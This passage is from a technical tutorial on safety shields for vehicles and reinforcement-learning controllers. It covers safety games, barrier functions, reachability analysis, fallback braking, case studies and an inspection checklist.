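In the small grid with a top speed of 4, the first pass marks the states at speed 4 with 0, 1 or 2 free cells, because the vehicle moves 3 cells even if it brakes. The second pass marks those with 3 or 4 free cells, because braking from them leads to a state that the first pass marked. The third marks the state with 5, and the fourth changes nothing. At speed 4, the vehicle therefore needs 6 free cells to stop, as before.

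The opponent represents everything the designer cannot predict. If each move could carry the vehicle one cell further than planned, full braking from speed 4 could take 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 cells. If the brakes could fail to slow the vehicle on any step, the opponent could make them fail on every step, and no moving vehicle would be safe. The game does not account for how unlikely a long run of failures is, so the designer has to rule out such runs in the model or use a method based on probabilities.

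### Limits on speed, acceleration and jerk

Some tasks limit how sharply a vehicle may brake or turn as well as where it may go. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, extend safety games to such limits. Their state contains only the vehicle's position s, and they calculate the rest from successive positions. With a time step of 1,

speed = s_t − s_{t−1},

acceleration = s_t − 2s_{t−1} + s_{t−2},

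jerk = s_t − 3s_{t−1} + 3s_{t−2} − s_{t−3}.

Speed is the first derivative of position, acceleration the second and jerk the third. A limit on the k-th derivative therefore involves k + 1 consecutive positions. Cano and colleagues prove that the shield needs to store only k of them, because the proposed move supplies the last one, so the safety game does not have to be played on histories of k + 1 positions. In the small grid, the rule that speed changes by at most one per step limits acceleration, so the shield stores two positions, which carry the same information as a position and a speed.

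In general, a shorter memory is not enough. The proof uses a game in which the controller receives one bit, passes through k − 1 identical cells and then has to reproduce the bit. A controller that remembers only the last k − 1 positions remembers only the identical cells, so it cannot reliably reproduce the bit.

The computation grows quickly with the length of the history. On a road of 100 cells, a jerk limit requires histories of three positions, and there are a million of these. If the vehicle moves forward by at most 9 cells per step, at most 10,000 of them can occur, and the algorithm can skip the rest without changing the result.

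The algorithm also saves computation by solving the limits one level at a time. It first finds the positions from which the vehicle can avoid the wall. It then applies the speed limit, considering only pairs of positions that end in one of those positions, and continues with acceleration and jerk. Adding a limit cannot make an unsafe history safe, so this method produces the same shield as solving for all the limits at once.

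The tests used a simulated car that approaches a wall on a two-dimensional grid, with random disturbances of up to one cell. The table shows five of the ten test cases, which ran on a laptop with a time limit of 60 seconds.

| Grid and highest derivative limited | Storing k + 1 positions | Storing k positions | Level by level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 × 40, third | 39.7 s, 2,420 MB | 1.9 s, 220 MB | 1.4 s, 219 MB |
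| 20 × 20, fifth (case 1) | 52.8 s, 4,661 MB | 8.1 s, 789 MB | 2.5 s, 132 MB |
| 20 × 20, fifth (case 2) | 46.5 s, 4,518 MB | 5.4 s, 607 MB | 6.5 s, 614 MB |
| 540 × 120, fourth (slower car) | Timeout | Timeout | 24.3 s, 883 MB |
| 540 × 120, fourth (faster car) | Timeout | Timeout | Timeout |

Across all ten cases, the three methods timed out four times, twice and once, respectively. Working level by level helps most when the lower levels rule out many histories. In the case that took 24.3 s, they removed about 90% of the candidates at each later level. In the second 20 × 20 case, they removed none until the last level, and the method was slightly slower than solving everything at once.

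These grids are small for a real road. With 20 cm cells, the largest would cover 108 m by 24 m. The guarantee also applies only to the car on the grid, and Cano and colleagues leave to future work the effect on a car that moves continuously.

### Barrier functions

A formula can replace the grid if the designer can find one. For the vehicle in the running example, with the line at position e and maximum braking B, a suitable formula is

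h = e − x − v²/2B.

This is how far short of the line the vehicle would stop if it braked fully from now on, so the safe set consists of the states where h is at least zero. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, keep h non-negative by requiring its rate of change ḣ to satisfy

ḣ ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = ah for a positive constant a. The margin h can then shrink no faster than exponentially, so it never falls below zero.

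For the vehicle, ḣ = −v(1 + u/B), and the condition becomes

u ≤ B(ah/v − 1).

When h is zero, this requires full braking. At 64 m and 16 m/s, h is 10.4 m. With a = 1 per second, the vehicle must already slow by at least 1.75 m/s², while with a = 2 it could accelerate at up to 1.5 m/s². A smaller a makes the vehicle brake earlier and more gently.

An older theorem requires only that h not decrease when it reaches zero. But controllers that act only at the boundary can switch abruptly back and forth. Ames and colleagues avoid this by also limiting ḣ inside the safe set.

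The difficult part is finding a function h whose condition the real brakes can satisfy. In their cruise-control example, Ames and colleagues first required a gap of 1.8 s to the car in front. The equivalent for the vehicle and the line is h = e − x − 1.8v. At 16.9 m/s, with h at zero, the condition would require braking at 9.4 m/s², nearly twice what the brakes can deliver. In the simulation by Ames and colleagues, acceleration exceeded typical comfort limits, so they designed two barriers that include the distance needed to slow down within a braking limit. One gives the largest possible safe set if rolling resistance is negligible, and the other is simpler but more cautious.

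Adding constraints can create the same problem. Kiss, Daş and colleagues (2026), in *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay*, point out that a limit on the state and a limit on the controls may each be achievable alone but not together. They derive a test for when both limits can be met.

### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

Designers who cannot write down h can compute it numerically. *CrossSafe* (2026) gives the rule for a system that moves in steps:

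V(s) = min{ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a))}.

Here ℓ(s) is the distance to a violation in state s, and f(s, a) is the state that follows when the controller takes action a in s. V(s) is the smallest distance that will occur from s onward if the controller always acts as well as possible. A computer can find V by making repeated passes over a grid of states, as in a safety game, but each cell holds a distance instead of a mark.

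Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is the continuous-time version, which replaces the rule with a differential equation that assumes the worst disturbance at every moment. For the vehicle and the line, without disturbances, the solution is e − x − v²/2B, the barrier function above. The numerical method computes this solution without assuming in advance that full braking is best, and can do the same for systems with steering or wind.

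The drawback is that the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, measured solve times on a workstation graphics card. A three-variable problem took 9 ms with 51 points per variable and 102 ms with 101 points. A four-variable problem took 16 ms with 31 points per variable and 220 ms with 51 points. Six variables with 51 points each would require 17.6 billion cells, or about 70 GB at four bytes per cell.

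Their fastest four-variable grid is coarse. If 31 points per variable had to cover 100 m and speeds up to 20 m/s, the points would be 3.3 m and 0.67 m/s apart. At 16.9 m/s, a difference of 0.67 m/s changes the stopping distance by more than 2 m.

A robot that discovers obstacles as it moves must recompute its safe set quickly, because each discovery changes the set. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, published a month before these measurements, calls grid methods impractical in real time. That is now too pessimistic for problems with two or three variables, but still true of most larger ones.

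Neural networks can approximate V without a grid. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, report accurate results on problems with up to 80 variables. But as Weekly and Bayen note, a learned function is harder to certify than a grid solution. If the learned function overestimates safety in some region, the shield will allow actions there that it should block.

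### Simulating the stop

A shield can also simulate each action, followed by a fixed fallback manoeuvre such as full braking, before allowing it. This avoids computing the whole safe set. In the general check that Krasowski and colleagues describe, every predicted state must be safe, and the last one must lie in a set where the system can remain safe. For the vehicle, the last state must be a standstill at or before the line.

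*Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) applies the same idea to controllers that update at fixed intervals. Its simulation holds each fallback command constant until the next update, as the real controller does. The states from which this simulated fallback succeeds form a control invariant set.

The simulation can include brake build-up, slopes and load without a new formula, and extra state variables slow it only slightly. A full stop from 16.9 m/s takes only seven control steps. But the safe set may be smaller than necessary because the shield considers only one manoeuvre. For example, a car that could steer around an obstacle will brake instead if braking is the only fallback.

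The simulation must continue until the vehicle stops. With a lookahead of one second, a vehicle 20 m from the line at 16.9 m/s would pass the check, because it travels only 14.4 m in one second of braking. However, it would still cross the line at 9.3 m/s.

### Coarse grids and gaps between updates

The methods need different information from the designer and tend to fail in different ways.

| Method | What it needs | Typical failure |
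|---|---|---|
| Safety game | A finite list of states, actions and possible outcomes | Too many states, or rounding that hides part of the stopping distance |
| Barrier function | A formula for h that suits the available brakes | No available action satisfies the condition |
| Hamilton–Jacobi reachability | Equations of motion and bounds on disturbances | A grid that is too large to solve or too coarse to trust |
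| Simulated stop | A simulator and a fallback manoeuvre | A lookahead that ends too early, or a fallback that works worse on the real machine |

Rounding errors can build up over a stop. Suppose a grid stores the vehicle's speed in whole metres per second, and full braking removes 2.5 m/s per step. If the model always rounds speed down, the vehicle appears to lose 3 m/s on most steps, and the calculated stopping distance from 16.9 m/s is only 22.0 m. A vehicle that began braking 22.0 m before the line would cross it at 8.1 m/s. Rounding up is safe but makes the vehicle brake earlier than necessary. It appears to lose only 2 m/s on most steps, as if its brakes delivered 4 m/s² instead of 5, and the calculated distance is 35.1 m.

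Barrier functions have a different problem, because ḣ describes only the current moment, while the controller holds each action for a whole step. In the earlier example with a = 2, the condition allowed 1.5 m/s² of acceleration at 64 m and 16 m/s. If the vehicle holds that acceleration for half a second, it will cross the line at about 1.6 m/s even if it then brakes fully. The condition also permits full acceleration when the vehicle is parked exactly on the line, because its speed is zero and ḣ is therefore zero whatever the throttle.

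*Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (Breeden, Garg and Panagou, 2021) corrects this by adding a margin to the condition. One of the paper's margins is half the step length multiplied by a bound on how fast ḣ can change during the step, which comes to 0.7 m/s in the running example. This lowers the greatest acceleration allowed at 64 m from 1.5 to 1.28 m/s², slightly below the 1.36 m/s² that the exact one-step test permits. However, where h is below 0.35 m, the condition requires more than full braking, so the usable safe set shrinks.

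The one-step test needs no such margin, because checking the end of the step covers the whole step: a vehicle that crosses the line stays across it. If the hazard were a narrow obstacle, a fast vehicle could pass through it between two checks.

*Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (Borquez, 2026) shows how much the gap between updates can matter for Hamilton–Jacobi sets. A simulated car drove at 0.3 m/s among round obstacles, with a controller that ignored them and a shield that took over only at the edge of the safe set. With updates every 0.1 to 0.4 s, only 5 to 11 of 100 runs avoided a collision. The car had often left the safe set by the time the shield could act.

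Borquez then made the shield take over wherever the car could leave the safe set within one step. This raised the number of safe runs to between 67 and 86. The remaining collisions occurred because the safe set still assumed that the shield could adjust the steering continuously while avoiding an obstacle. Full braking in a straight line doesn't have this problem, because the best action is the same throughout.

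### A racing car that brakes and steers

F1TENTH is a research platform for racing cars a tenth of normal size. In *Safe reinforcement learning for high-speed autonomous racing*, Evans, Jordaan and Engelbrecht (2023) built a shield, which they call a supervisor, for the F1TENTH simulator. The car has to stay on the track without skidding, so it may need to slow down well before a bend.

For a car with wheelbase L and steering angle δ, on a surface with friction coefficient b, they limit the speed to

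v < √(bgL / tan|δ|),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. With their values, b = 0.523 and L = 0.33 m, the car can use its full steering angle of 0.4 radians (23°) only below about 2 m/s. At its top speed of 6 m/s, it can steer by at most 2.7°. The formula covers only the sideways force, so it leaves out the grip that braking itself uses.

To keep the grid manageable, they combined speed and steering into 30 permitted pairs, leaving out any that would make the car skid. They also calculated which pairs the car can reach from each pair in one step, given its limits on acceleration and steering rate. A car at 6 m/s therefore cannot switch straight to a slow, sharp turn, and the safe set accounts for the room it needs to slow down first.

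The other state variables are the car's position, in blocks of 2.5 cm, and its direction, in 41 intervals. The algorithm starts with all states on the track and repeatedly deletes those from which no action leads to a remaining state. This is a safety game without an opponent, since each action has only one outcome. The four test tracks had 225 to 559 million states each and needed 200 to 600 MB of storage. The algorithm finished after 29 to 31 passes and kept about 44% of the states. During a race, the supervisor only has to predict the next state and look it up.

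Evans and colleagues tested the supervisor with a planner that chose speeds and steering angles at random. The car never crashed, although the supervisor changed 74–77% of the actions. This is strong evidence that the supervisor works in the simulator, but not proof. The safe set depends on rounded states, and 50 laps without a crash is still compatible with a crash rate of about 6% per lap.

The supervisor also tolerated some error in the car's measured position. With random errors that had a standard deviation of 20 cm, the car crashed on only one lap across all the speed limits tested. At 60 cm, most laps ended in a crash. A safety game could allow for such errors by letting the opponent choose them, but the safe set would be smaller.

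They measured the loss of speed using a planner that followed an optimised racing line. At low speed limits, the supervisor added no more than 3 s per lap on the 237 m Spanish track, but the difference grew as the limit rose towards 6 m/s. With the supervisor, the car drove just as fast on the straights but more slowly in the corners.

Evans and colleagues attribute the slower cornering to the length of the time step. They computed the safe set for a car that held each action for 0.2 s, while the planner could change the action every 0.1 s. A shorter step would have needed a finer grid, which was too large to compute.

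## Building a shield that corrects unsafe actions

Once the designer can test whether an action keeps the vehicle in the safe set, the shield needs only a few more lines of code. The harder part is choosing an action to replace a rejected one and making sure that this replacement is always available.

### The control loop

A shield for the vehicle and the line can run this loop:

```
every 0.5 s:
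    observe    s = (x, v), the measured position and speed
    propose    a = policy(s)
    check      ok = does (s, a) pass the one-step test?
    correct    if ok, u = a; otherwise u = correction(s, a)
    act        apply u until the next step
    log        s, a and u
```

With the line at 100 m and brakes of 5 m/s², the one-step test from the section on stopping distance becomes

x + 0.5v + 0.125a + (v + 0.5a)²/10 ≤ 100.

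If the vehicle would come to rest within the step, it only has to stop at or before the line. The log records the proposed action a and the applied action u, because an inspector needs both to calculate the intervention rate.

### Masking, replacement and projection

The shield in this loop is a post-shield because it corrects the agent's choice. A pre-shield offers the agent only safe actions. Cano and colleagues call either kind sound if the shielded system always obeys the safety rule. A sound shield is also minimally interfering if it blocks or changes an action only when that action could lead to a violation.

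Krasowski and colleagues divide the methods into three groups by how they change the action. Let φ(s, a) be 1 if the check verifies that action a is safe in state s, and 0 otherwise.

Masking is the pre-shield method. If the agent chooses from a list, the mask sets the probability of each unsafe action to zero and rescales the rest:

π_m(a|s) = φ(s, a)π(a|s) / Σ φ(s, a′)π(a′|s),

where the sum runs over all actions a′ on the list.

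Replacement lets the agent choose any action, but swaps an unsafe choice for a safe action that need not resemble it. The substitute can be a random safe action or the output of a fail-safe controller, such as full braking.

Projection swaps an unsafe choice for the closest safe action. It solves

u = the action â that minimises dist(a, â) subject to φ(s, â) = 1,

where dist is a measure of distance chosen by the designer. For the vehicle, this is the difference between two accelerations.

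Masking needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, several common algorithms have versions that do. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides a software wrapper that passes the agent a true-or-false entry for each action at every step. Masking also requires verifying many actions per step, while replacing unsafe actions with a fixed fallback requires checking only the proposed action. Krasowski and colleagues consider a fail-safe controller the only feasible option when there is too little time to compute the whole set of safe actions.

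A post-shield is easier to add, and it works even with an already trained policy. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the agent submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one. The shield substitutes an action of its own only if every action on the list is unsafe.

### Full acceleration at 64 m

In the earlier example of the vehicle at 64 m and 16 m/s, the one-step test rejects the agent's request for 2 m/s² but would accept up to 1.36 m/s².

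For masking, suppose the agent chooses between accelerations of −5, −2.5, 0, 1 and 2 m/s², with probabilities of 70% for 2, 20% for 1 and 10% for 0. The mask removes 2 m/s², which raises the probability of 1 to 67% and of 0 to 33%. The table assumes that the agent then picks 1 m/s².

| Method | Applied action | Position after 0.5 s | Speed after 0.5 s | Stopping point if it then brakes fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
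| No shield | 2 m/s² | 72.25 m | 17.0 m/s | 101.2 m |
| Masking | 1 m/s² | 72.1 m | 16.5 m/s | 99.4 m |
| Replacement by full braking | −5 m/s² | 71.4 m | 13.5 m/s | 89.6 m |
| Projection | 1.36 m/s² | 72.2 m | 16.7 m/s | 100.0 m |

Masking is more complicated when the agent can choose any acceleration in a range. Krasowski and colleagues stretch or shrink the agent's whole range to fit the safe one. Here, this rescaling changes a request for 2 m/s² to 1.36 m/s², but it also changes a request to coast into braking at 0.45 m/s², even though coasting was safe.

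Their version also requires the safe range to have the same centre as the full range. For the vehicle, this would limit acceleration to between −4.36 and 1.36 m/s², which rules out full braking. At the edge of the safe set, where only full braking is safe, no safe range has that centre. A braking shield should therefore drop this requirement, which the rescaling formula doesn't need when there is only one control.

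### Choosing the fallback action

The corrections differ more over a whole run. Suppose the agent is broken and outputs full acceleration at every step. With projection, the vehicle accelerates fully for 8 s, accelerates at 1.36 m/s² for one step and then brakes fully. It stops at the line after 11.8 s, almost exactly the fastest possible time.

When the shield replaces unsafe actions with full braking, the vehicle brakes for one step at 64 m. It then has enough room to accelerate again, so the shield permits another half-second of full throttle before the vehicle brakes to a stop. The vehicle lurches between 2 and −5 m/s² and comes to rest after 11.9 s, 0.6 m short of the line. It creeps forward once more and stays 0.25 m short, because the shield rejects every further request for full throttle.

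A designer can prevent the lurching by making the shield brake to a standstill once it intervenes. The vehicle then stops at 89.6 m and takes about 15 s in total to reach the line.

Projection is therefore the best choice for speed, but it leaves no margin. If the brakes deliver only 4 m/s², the vehicle that projection lets reach 72.2 m will cross the line at about 7.5 m/s. A vehicle that started braking at 64 m and kept braking would stop at 96 m even with the weaker brakes.

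The two approaches can work together. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, report that advanced designs typically use small corrections for minor deviations and switch to a backup policy when these would not be enough. The switch can happen at a chosen margin inside the safe set. With a 5 m margin, for example, the backup would take over when full braking would stop the vehicle less than 5 m short of the line.

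A separate backup controller is useful if it can keep working when the main one fails. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) describes how to plan a fallback that relies only on its own measurements, in case the main perception system becomes unreliable. *Realtime Global Optimization of a Fail-Safe Emergency Stop Maneuver* (2024) describes a stop that can be carried out without electronics. A container of pressurised hydraulic fluid can apply the brakes through a valve, which the car's computer regularly readjusts to suit the current situation. If all the electronics fail, the valve's last setting determines how the car brakes.

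### Comfort and bad places to stop

The simplest way to make a fallback comfortable is to brake more gently, but the safe set must then be based on the gentler braking. If the vehicle never braked harder than 2 m/s², it would have to start slowing at 50 m, and its fastest run would take 14.1 s instead of 11.8 s. To avoid losing this time, a designer can use gentle braking first and full braking only when it is needed. Similarly, UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping, in the copy on Lexploria, requires a car that has temporarily come too close to the one in front to restore the gap without harsh braking, unless an emergency manoeuvre becomes necessary.

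Comfort rules inside the shield also increase the stopping distance. *How to ensure a safe control strategy?* gives the example of a rule that forbids a train to switch directly between traction and braking, so it has to coast in between. In the running example, one coasting step would add the same 8.5 m as a half-second braking delay. If the designer adds such a rule without recalculating the safe set, the rule may forbid the fallback when it is needed.

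Stopping can be dangerous in some places, such as on a level crossing. Suppose a crossing runs from 85 to 95 m. A vehicle at 64 m travelling at 16 m/s would stop at 89.6 m under full braking, in the middle of the crossing. To stop between the crossing and the line, it must brake at a steady rate between 3.6 and 4.1 m/s². The shield therefore has to check that the fallback stops the vehicle in a safe place as well as before the line. It would be wiser for the shield to slow the vehicle earlier, while it can still stop before the crossing.

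Other traffic can also make a stop or a lane change unsafe. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) simulates a car attempting to change lanes while another vehicle approaches fast from behind. The checker predicts everywhere the approaching vehicle could be, finds that this area overlaps the fail-safe path, and rejects the lane change. If the last planned path is no longer safe, the system can follow the fail-safe path. An emergency stop is the last resort, for cases where the assumptions behind the fail-safe path have failed.

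*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) defines a longer sequence of fallbacks for when no proposed action passes the check. The robot first tries a safe stop, then backs up to its last state with a safe option, then searches for a new plan, and finally asks a human to take over. The paper requires developers to report how often each fallback occurs alongside the collision rate, because a robot that constantly stops can avoid collisions without being useful.

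### Keeping a safe action available

A shield must never let the system reach a state in which every action fails the check. Krasowski and colleagues prove by induction that this can't happen if two conditions hold. The system must start in a state with a verified safe action, and the check must approve an action only if every state it could lead to also has one. Full braking meets the second condition for the vehicle because it doesn't change the stopping point.

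For more complicated fallbacks, the shield can store a complete plan. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) describes a car that carries out a new plan only if it can find a safe fallback from the next state, whatever other road users do. Otherwise it follows the fallback found one step earlier. The car stays safe when a search fails, provided that it started with a safe plan and its predictions cover everything other road users might do.

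The same principle applies if the computer is too slow to finish a plan in time. *Safety-Oriented Dynamic Path Planning for Automated Vehicles* (2025) lists three substitutes: the latest safe intermediate result, a part of the previous plan that is still valid, or a path that stops the car.

The vehicle must not repeat its last action when an update is missing. Suppose projection has just applied 1.36 m/s² and the next update never arrives. If the motor holds that acceleration for another half-second, the vehicle will cross the line at 10.4 m/s even if it then brakes fully. The brake controller should therefore have its own timer and start braking when no new command arrives.

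A disturbance can still push the system out of the safe set. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends a predefined action for this case, such as braking or landing, or else the safest action available. For the vehicle, the predefined action and the safest action are both full braking, which gives the lowest speed at the line.

### The first shielded learning agents

Shields were first attached to conventional systems, and Alshiekh and colleagues adapted them to reinforcement learning. They write the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the level always stays below 100 litres". They combine the rule with a simplified model of the environment and solve the resulting safety game.

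Of their four test settings, the water tank is the closest to a stopping problem. The tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. Once open, it could therefore add 6 litres before the controller can close it, much as a vehicle travels some distance before it can stop. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

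The other settings were two small grid worlds, a simulated car and the Atari game Seaquest. In both grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured areas in order without hitting walls, and in one it also had to avoid a moving opponent. The car had to drive around a block without hitting the walls, and the submarine in Seaquest had to surface before its oxygen ran out.

| Setting | Time to compute the shield | Result with the shield |
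|---|---|---|
| Grid worlds | 2 s and 0.6 s | No negative rewards, and usually faster learning |
| Car | 2 s | No crashes, while the unshielded car still crashed at the end of training |
| Seaquest | Not given | No violations, and similar scores |
| Water tank | Under 1 s | The same final policy as without a shield, but much sooner |

These results show that a small model can be enough to protect a complex agent. In Seaquest, the agent learned from screen images, but the shield needed only the depth, the oxygen level and the number of divers on board. The results are weaker evidence that shields would work on real machines, because the grid-world shields had an exact model of the environment and the paper presents the comparisons as learning curves, without violation rates.

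### A train shield with a search tree

*How to ensure a safe control strategy?* applies a post-shield to simulated trains on Line 17 of the Chengdu metro. The tests cover eight sections of track in both directions, with a 338-tonne train that can accelerate and brake at up to 1.2 m/s². The shield prevents the train from exceeding the speed limit. The reward covers energy use, punctuality and comfort.

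When the shield rejects an action, a tree search selects the replacement. It tries each safe alternative, simulates up to a few steps ahead with the agent's policy, and discards branches that become unsafe. It then picks the alternative with the highest predicted reward. A second neural network learns to imitate the best complete runs, so that the final controller needs fewer corrections.

The study tested this design with two learning algorithms, SAC and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), and compared it with a plain shield. The table averages the published figures over the 16 runs.

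| Algorithm | Overspeeding with the full design | Travel time compared with the timetable | Corrections per run, plain shield | Corrections per run, full design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0 | 10% longer | 41 | 0.1 |
| DDPG | 0 | 10% longer | 61 | 10 |

The trains never broke the speed limit, but each version was slower than the timetable on 15 of the 16 runs. Of the 32 average times, 5 exceeded the 30 s margin the study allowed. The figures don't show how much of the reduction in corrections came from the search tree and how much from the imitating network. The study also doesn't report how often unshielded agents broke the speed limit or how accurately the trains stopped at platforms.

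Computing time was not a problem. Most decisions took less than 0.02 s, well within the usual control cycle of 0.2 s.

Controllers trained on one section were also tested on the other seven. A train that always demands full traction might still complete a run, because the shield slows it whenever necessary, as in the example of the broken agent. The number of corrections in such runs, which ranged from 34 to 163, therefore served as a baseline for a controller that has learned nothing useful.

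The transferred SAC controller needed no corrections on its seven new sections, but it took 391 s on a section scheduled for 204 s and 500 s on one scheduled for 259 s. A low intervention rate can mean that the agent drives too slowly to need the shield.

### Emergency braking with three vehicles

Full braking is sometimes the wrong fallback even when stopping is right. Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg (2025), in *How to Brake?*, simulate three heavy vehicles in a line. The first brakes at its maximum of 6 m/s². The middle one responds after 0.5 s and can brake at up to 7 m/s², and the last brakes at 6 m/s² after 0.8 s. If the middle vehicle brakes as hard as possible, the last one may run into it. The middle vehicle receives the speeds, distances and braking abilities of the others by radio.

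The analytical rule calculates the constant deceleration that causes the least total harm. The paper bases harm on the vehicles' masses and the square of their relative speed at impact. A learned policy can instead vary the braking over time. When the alarm arrives, the combined system simulates the policy's whole manoeuvre and uses it only if the predicted harm is no higher than under the rule.

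In the main test, Wang and colleagues drew 10,000 random scenarios with speeds of 18 to 22 m/s and gaps of 5 to 10 m. They trained the policy with either SAC or proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy.

| Method for the middle vehicle | Scenarios with a collision | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum braking | 93.9% | 33.6 |
| Analytical rule | 85.2% | 9.9 |
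| Rule combined with SAC | 59.0% | 5.7 |
| Rule combined with PPO | 59.7% | 5.6 |

The combined system's collision rate is 59%, largely because the gaps are very short. The last vehicle's stopping point often lies beyond that of the first, and then no action by the middle vehicle can prevent a collision. Based on the stated speeds, gaps and delays, this happens in roughly 56% of the scenarios, so the combined system avoids nearly all the collisions it could.

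In a second test, Wang and colleagues deliberately used a PPO policy that had not finished training. Over 5,000 episodes, this policy on its own collided less often than the rule (74.7% against 85.3%) but caused more harm on average (12.2 against 9.9), so some of its collisions must have been severe. Combining the policy with the rule lowered the collision rate to 59.9% and the average harm to 7.4.

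This system isn't strictly a shield, because it doesn't keep the vehicles inside a safe set. It guarantees only that the chosen manoeuvre is predicted to be no more harmful than the rule's, and that prediction depends on the other vehicles braking as expected. The tests don't measure lost travel time, because they begin only when the emergency does.

### What the guarantee covers

For the vehicle and the line, the shield guarantees that the vehicle never crosses the line, whatever the agent proposes, if all of these assumptions hold:

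- The vehicle starts in a state from which full braking would stop it in time.
- The brakes always deliver at least 5 m/s², and the vehicle never accelerates more than the shield has allowed.
- The measured position and speed are correct, or the check includes a margin for their errors.
- Each command takes effect at once, and the next one arrives within 0.5 s.
- The software carries out the test correctly, and nothing after the shield can change its command.

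The guarantee doesn't include reaching the line, so the vehicle stuck 0.25 m short still satisfies the guarantee. In traffic, it may not cover every collision either. Krasowski and colleagues note that designers often weaken the requirement so that unavoidable collisions caused by other road users don't count as violations.

The agent and the shield may also rely on the same false assumption. Zheng and colleagues give the example of an icy road that neither of them models. When this happens, nothing in the shield's log looks unusual.

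A less obvious weakness of the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues is that the shield allows every action once the environment has departed from the model. Their safety game counts any behaviour outside the model as a win for the controller, because the shield only has to work where the model is correct. For a real vehicle, the builder should reverse this default. If the vehicle slows less than the model allows, the shield should brake and report a fault.

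### Checklist for inspecting a shield

An inspector can check most of these points without knowing how the agent works:

- Ask for the safety rule in writing, with units and the exact point or limit that the system must not pass.
- Find the assumed braking rate, delay and sensor error, and compare each with measurements from the real machine.
- Confirm that the system refuses to start outside the safe set.
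- Replace the agent with one that always demands full acceleration, and then with one that acts at random. Neither should cause an overshoot.
- Start the system at the edge of the safe set and check that the fallback stops it in time.
- Interrupt the shield's computer during a run. The vehicle should brake without waiting for a new command.
- Weaken the simulated brakes until the vehicle overshoots, and record how far they were below the assumed rate.
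- Check where each fallback ends, and whether standing still there is safe.
- Look for other software or controls that can change the command after the shield has approved it.
- Read the intervention rate together with the travel time and the number of completed runs.
- Repeat the inspection after any change to the brakes, the load, the control step or the comfort rules.

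## Training an agent with the shield switched on

A shield can also run during training, so that the agent doesn't overshoot even while it is still acting at random. This matters most when the agent trains on a real machine. But the shield brakes whenever the agent fails to, so the agent may never learn to brake.

### An agent that leaves the braking to the shield

Suppose the vehicle in the running example trains with a projecting shield and the same reward of −0.5 per step. As the earlier broken-agent example showed, an agent with this shield can request full acceleration at every step and still stop at the line in almost the fastest possible time.

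An agent that brakes at the right moment by itself earns the same reward as one that holds full throttle and relies on the shield to brake. Training therefore does not favour learning to brake, and constant full throttle is much easier to learn. The only sign of a problem is the intervention rate, since the shield changes 8 of the 24 actions. Without the shield, the full-throttle agent would cross the line after 10 s at 20 m/s.

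An agent that depends on the shield adds no protection of its own. This does no harm while the shield works, but if the shield overestimates the vehicle's braking power or receives a wrong position, nothing else slows the vehicle in time.

### Which action the learner records

After each step, the learning algorithm stores the state, the action, the reward and the next state. When the shield has changed the action, the designer must decide which action to store. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four options. The table shows them for the vehicle at 64 m and 16 m/s, when the agent requests 2 m/s² and the shield brakes fully instead. The penalty for an intervention is p points.

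| Option | Recorded action | Recorded reward |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | 2 m/s² | −0.5 |
| Proposed action with penalty | 2 m/s² | −0.5 − p |
| Executed action | −5 m/s² | −0.5 |
| Both | One record of each of the previous two | −0.5 − p and −0.5 |

The recorded next state is always the real one, 71.4 m and 13.5 m/s. An agent that learns from its proposed actions therefore learns that requesting full throttle at 64 m slows the vehicle down, which is true only with the shield on. An agent that learns from the executed actions learns correctly how the vehicle responds to them, but learns nothing about what its own request would have done.

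Recording the executed action also causes trouble for on-policy algorithms such as PPO, which assume their data come from the current policy. Suppose the policy draws its acceleration from a normal distribution with mean μ = 1.5 m/s² and standard deviation σ = 0.5 m/s². In a basic policy-gradient method, a recorded action a shifts the mean in proportion to (a − μ)/σ² times how much better or worse the result was than expected. An action of −5 m/s² is 13 standard deviations from the mean, so it shifts the policy 13 times as strongly as an action one standard deviation away. If the shield had projected the request to 1.36 m/s², the recorded action would have been well within the policy's usual range.

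Experiments by Krasowski and colleagues fit this explanation. Recording the executed action helped agents with a projecting shield but harmed those whose shield replaced the action, and the harm was clearest with PPO. They recommend recording executed actions only with off-policy algorithms such as SAC, which can learn from actions that another policy chose.

Hamilton and colleagues describe another option but have not yet tested it. The agent would store the rejected action, with an estimate of its result, alongside the executed one. A shield that simulates every proposed action already has this estimate, so the agent could learn about exceeding the limit without doing so.

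### Hamilton and colleagues' 880 agents

Hamilton and colleagues ran the largest experiment on whether agents come to depend on the shield. They trained 880 agents, using ten random seeds for each of 88 combinations of task, algorithm, shield and training method. They then tested every final policy 100 times with the shield on and 100 times with it off.

The experiments used three tasks. In the first, a pendulum had to stay within 1 radian (57°) of upright for 200 steps. The other two were two- and three-dimensional versions of the spacecraft docking task, with the speed limit described earlier, which tightens as the craft approaches its target. The craft also had to stay below 10 m/s in each direction, but this second limit never mattered, because a run ended if the craft was more than 200 m from its target, and at that distance the first limit is only 0.61 m/s.

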